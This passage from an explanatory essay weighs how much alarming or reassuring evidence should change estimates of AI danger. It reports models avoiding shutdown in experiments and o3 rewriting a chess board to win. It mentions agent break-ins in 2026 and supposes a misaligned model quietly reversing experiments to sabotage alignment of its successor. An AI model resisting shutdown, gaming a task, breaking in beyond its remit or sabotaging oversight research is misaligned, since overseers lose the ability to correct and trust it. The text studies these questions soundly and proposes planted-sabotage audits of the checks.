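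Summerfield and colleagues also suggest testing whether the frightening part of a scenario affects the model's behaviour. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and then tell it to shut down, and it sometimes avoids the shutdown. Researchers could give a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavered just as often, the shutdown result would be evidence of confusion rather than a wish to survive. Summerfield and colleagues do accept that a study of chess, in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, supports the claim that the model often cheats.

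Their criticism concerns the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing an alarming result if the model has no dangerous disposition. They think that researchers' choice of scenarios makes this chance high, or at least that nobody has measured it. This doesn't show that the risk is low. The break-ins of 2026 are harder to explain this way, because no researcher had written a story to provoke them. But many of the agents involved were taking cybersecurity tests in which their task was to attack something, so those cases also need to be compared with what a well-behaved but confused agent would have done.

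The table expresses each view in invented numbers, starting from a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. None of the people named has endorsed these numbers.

| View | Evidence | Chance of the evidence if dangerous | Chance if not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour is reassuring (Garriga-Alonso) | No visible plotting | 8% | 99% | 0.9% |
| Good behaviour is weak evidence (Hubinger) | No visible plotting | 90% | 99% | 9.2% |
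| Alarming cases are over-counted (Summerfield and colleagues) | Published cases of scheming | 95% | 90% | 10.5% |
| Alarming cases at face value | Published cases of scheming | 95% | 10% | 51% |

Hubinger's view and Summerfield's are compatible. A person can hold that neither good behaviour in ordinary use nor bad behaviour in invented scenarios is much evidence about catastrophe, and their risk estimate will then change little.

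### Dangerous now or dangerous later

"Dangerous" also covers two possibilities. A model may already have harmful goals that would probably show, or the methods used to train it may produce such goals only in more capable successors. Suppose someone gives the first a 3% chance and the second 7%. Suppose also that a model has a 10% chance of a clean record if it already has harmful goals, and a 99% chance if it doesn't. A clean record then lowers the first probability from 3% to 0.3%, but the second rises slightly, to about 7.2%. The total falls only from 10% to 7.5%. If the starting figures were swapped, the total would fall to 4%.

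Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger disagree largely about this split and about whether developers will get useful warnings on the way. Garriga-Alonso expects progress to be gradual enough that developers can learn from many failures and use one aligned model to check the next. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but he worries that a misaligned model could quietly sabotage the research meant to align its successor, without needing to seize power itself. It might reverse the results of a few experiments, and people might not notice until the successor was in use.

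A clean record would be much better evidence against that danger if developers regularly planted sabotage in their own research and published how often their checks caught it. Suppose the checks caught 95 of 100 planted cases and then found no sabotage in 10,000 real experiments. By the rule of three, at most about three experiments in 10,000 would contain sabotage of the kind that was planted. This limit would not cover sabotage too subtle for anyone at the company to have thought of planting.
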